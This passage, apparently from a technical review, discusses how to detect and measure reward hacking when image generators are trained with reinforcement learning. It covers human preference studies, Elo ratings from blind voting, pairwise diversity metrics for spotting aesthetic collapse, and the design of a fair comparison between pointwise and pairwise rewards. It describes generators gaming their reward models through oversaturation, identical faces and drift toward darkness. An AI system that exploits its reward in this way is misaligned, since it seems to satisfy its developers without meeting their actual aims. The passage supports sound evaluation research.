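That result confirms that the correction reduced the damage, but it doesn't show that hacking stopped. People could prefer the corrected generator's images and still like the original generator's best. The composite score for the corrected GenEval run was 0.89, better than 0.84 but below the starting level. The study also left out the PickScore task, where human judgment would have been most useful because the composite score didn't match how the images looked.

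A sample of 100 pairs is large enough to detect only large differences. If people were equally likely to prefer either generator, the measured share preferring one of them would fall between about 40% and 60% in 95% of such samples. With 400 pairs, the range would be about 45% to 55%.

Public voting sites collect judgments on a larger scale. Xu and colleagues report results from one where users choose between two images without knowing which models made them. The site turns the votes into Elo ratings, a system from chess in which the gap between two ratings predicts how often one side wins. Qwen-Image-2.0 rose from 1115 before reinforcement learning to 1193 for the finished model. For a gap of $d$ points, the expected win rate is

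$$\frac{1}{1+10^{-d/400}}$$

With a gap of 78 points, users would be expected to prefer the new model's image 61% of the time. The rating rose in all eight of the site's categories, including by 93 points for 3D modeling and 91 for photorealism. A model whose images were badly oversaturated or looked artificial would be unlikely to gain that much in photorealism.

The votes can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, though. Xu and colleagues trained one model to generate images and another to edit them, then trained a single model to imitate both. In their examples, the final model's images look better than those from a model trained directly on both tasks with reinforcement learning. Part of the 78 points may therefore come from the imitation training.

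Votes can also reward mild hacking. A user choosing quickly between two pictures makes the same kind of judgment that preference scorers learn from. If users favor vivid color or attractive faces in these choices, a generator that exaggerates them may win votes, at least until the exaggeration becomes obvious. Users also compare only one image from each model per vote, so they have little chance to notice that a generator gives every portrait the same face.

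### Measuring variety

An average of separate image scores has the same limitation. Eight copies of a picture that scores 6 have the same average as eight different pictures that each score 6. Detecting aesthetic collapse requires a measure that compares images with one another.

Kang and colleagues use the average distance between all pairs in a set of $n$ images:

$$D = \frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j} d(x_i, x_j)$$

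Two metrics, LPIPS and DreamSim, measure the distance $d$ between images. LPIPS compares an image-recognition network's internal responses to the two images, so it is sensitive to local patterns and textures. DreamSim takes 1 minus the cosine similarity between features trained to match people's judgments of which images look alike. Identical images have a distance of zero under both.

The table gives both measures for their experiment with a limited number of queries to an aesthetics predictor. SQDF is their own method.

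| Method | Aesthetics | LPIPS distance | DreamSim distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with KL penalty | 6.63 | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| SEIKO | 7.80 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| SQDF | 7.87 | 0.49 | 0.53 |

SEIKO's images are more alike than SQDF's, but how much more depends on the measure. The distance between SQDF's images is 1.4 times that between SEIKO's by LPIPS and 2.2 times by DreamSim, so a paper that reports only one measure could make a collapse look mild or severe.

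Greater distance between images is not always better, because random distortions can also increase it, and a prompt that specifies every detail should produce similar pictures. Diversity can also stay high while every image becomes darker, because the subjects and layouts still differ. A developer could detect this drift by comparing average brightness and color saturation with the original generator's values for the same prompts and starting noise. These measurements need no reward model, and they would have quantified the darkening that Wang and colleagues show only in pictures.

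### A fair test of pointwise and pairwise rewards

The most direct way to test whether pairwise rewards reduce hacking is to have people compare generators trained with each kind of reward, at equal training length or equal distance from the reference model. The published comparisons do not appear to include such a test. Wang and colleagues used model scores and example images. Xu and colleagues showed images for three prompts and compared two pointwise scorers. Zhang and colleagues ran both of their driving experiments for 200 steps, but showed only example frames from the trained generators.

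A fair test would start two runs from the same generator, with the same prompts, group size and learning rate. Both reward models should start from the same vision-language model and be trained on the same human judgments, so that a more accurate reward model could not explain the result. Each run would need to be repeated several times, because a single run may do well by luck.

It is harder to decide when in training to compare the generators. Kang and colleagues compare methods at equal reward, for instance by showing images from the point where each generator reached an aesthetics score of 8.0. That works when every method uses the same reward, but not when comparing pointwise with pairwise rewards, because a pairwise judge's average win rate stays at 0.5 and can't be matched to a pointwise score.

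Comparing the two methods after the same number of training steps shows which gives better images for that much training, but it favors a method that merely learns slowly. Suppose that after 400 steps the KL divergence from the reference model is 8 for the pointwise generator and 2 for the pairwise generator. People may prefer the pairwise images because that generator has hardly changed. The pointwise generator might have produced equally good images at step 100, when its divergence was also 2.

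Researchers should save copies of the pointwise and pairwise generators throughout training and compare them both at equal steps and at equal divergence from the starting model. If the pairwise generator were better only at equal steps, its advantage would come from changing more slowly, which a lower learning rate or a KL penalty could also achieve. If it were also better at equal divergence, pairwise rewards would have improved the generator more for the same amount of change. Comparing the best copy from each run would show whether pairwise training reaches a higher peak quality.

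The judges should see randomly chosen images without knowing which generator made them. The comparisons should include the original generator, because otherwise the winner could be worse than the model that training started from. Some comparisons should show a grid of images from each generator, with several prompts and several samples per prompt, because changes such as a drift toward darkness are much easier to see in a grid than in a single image.
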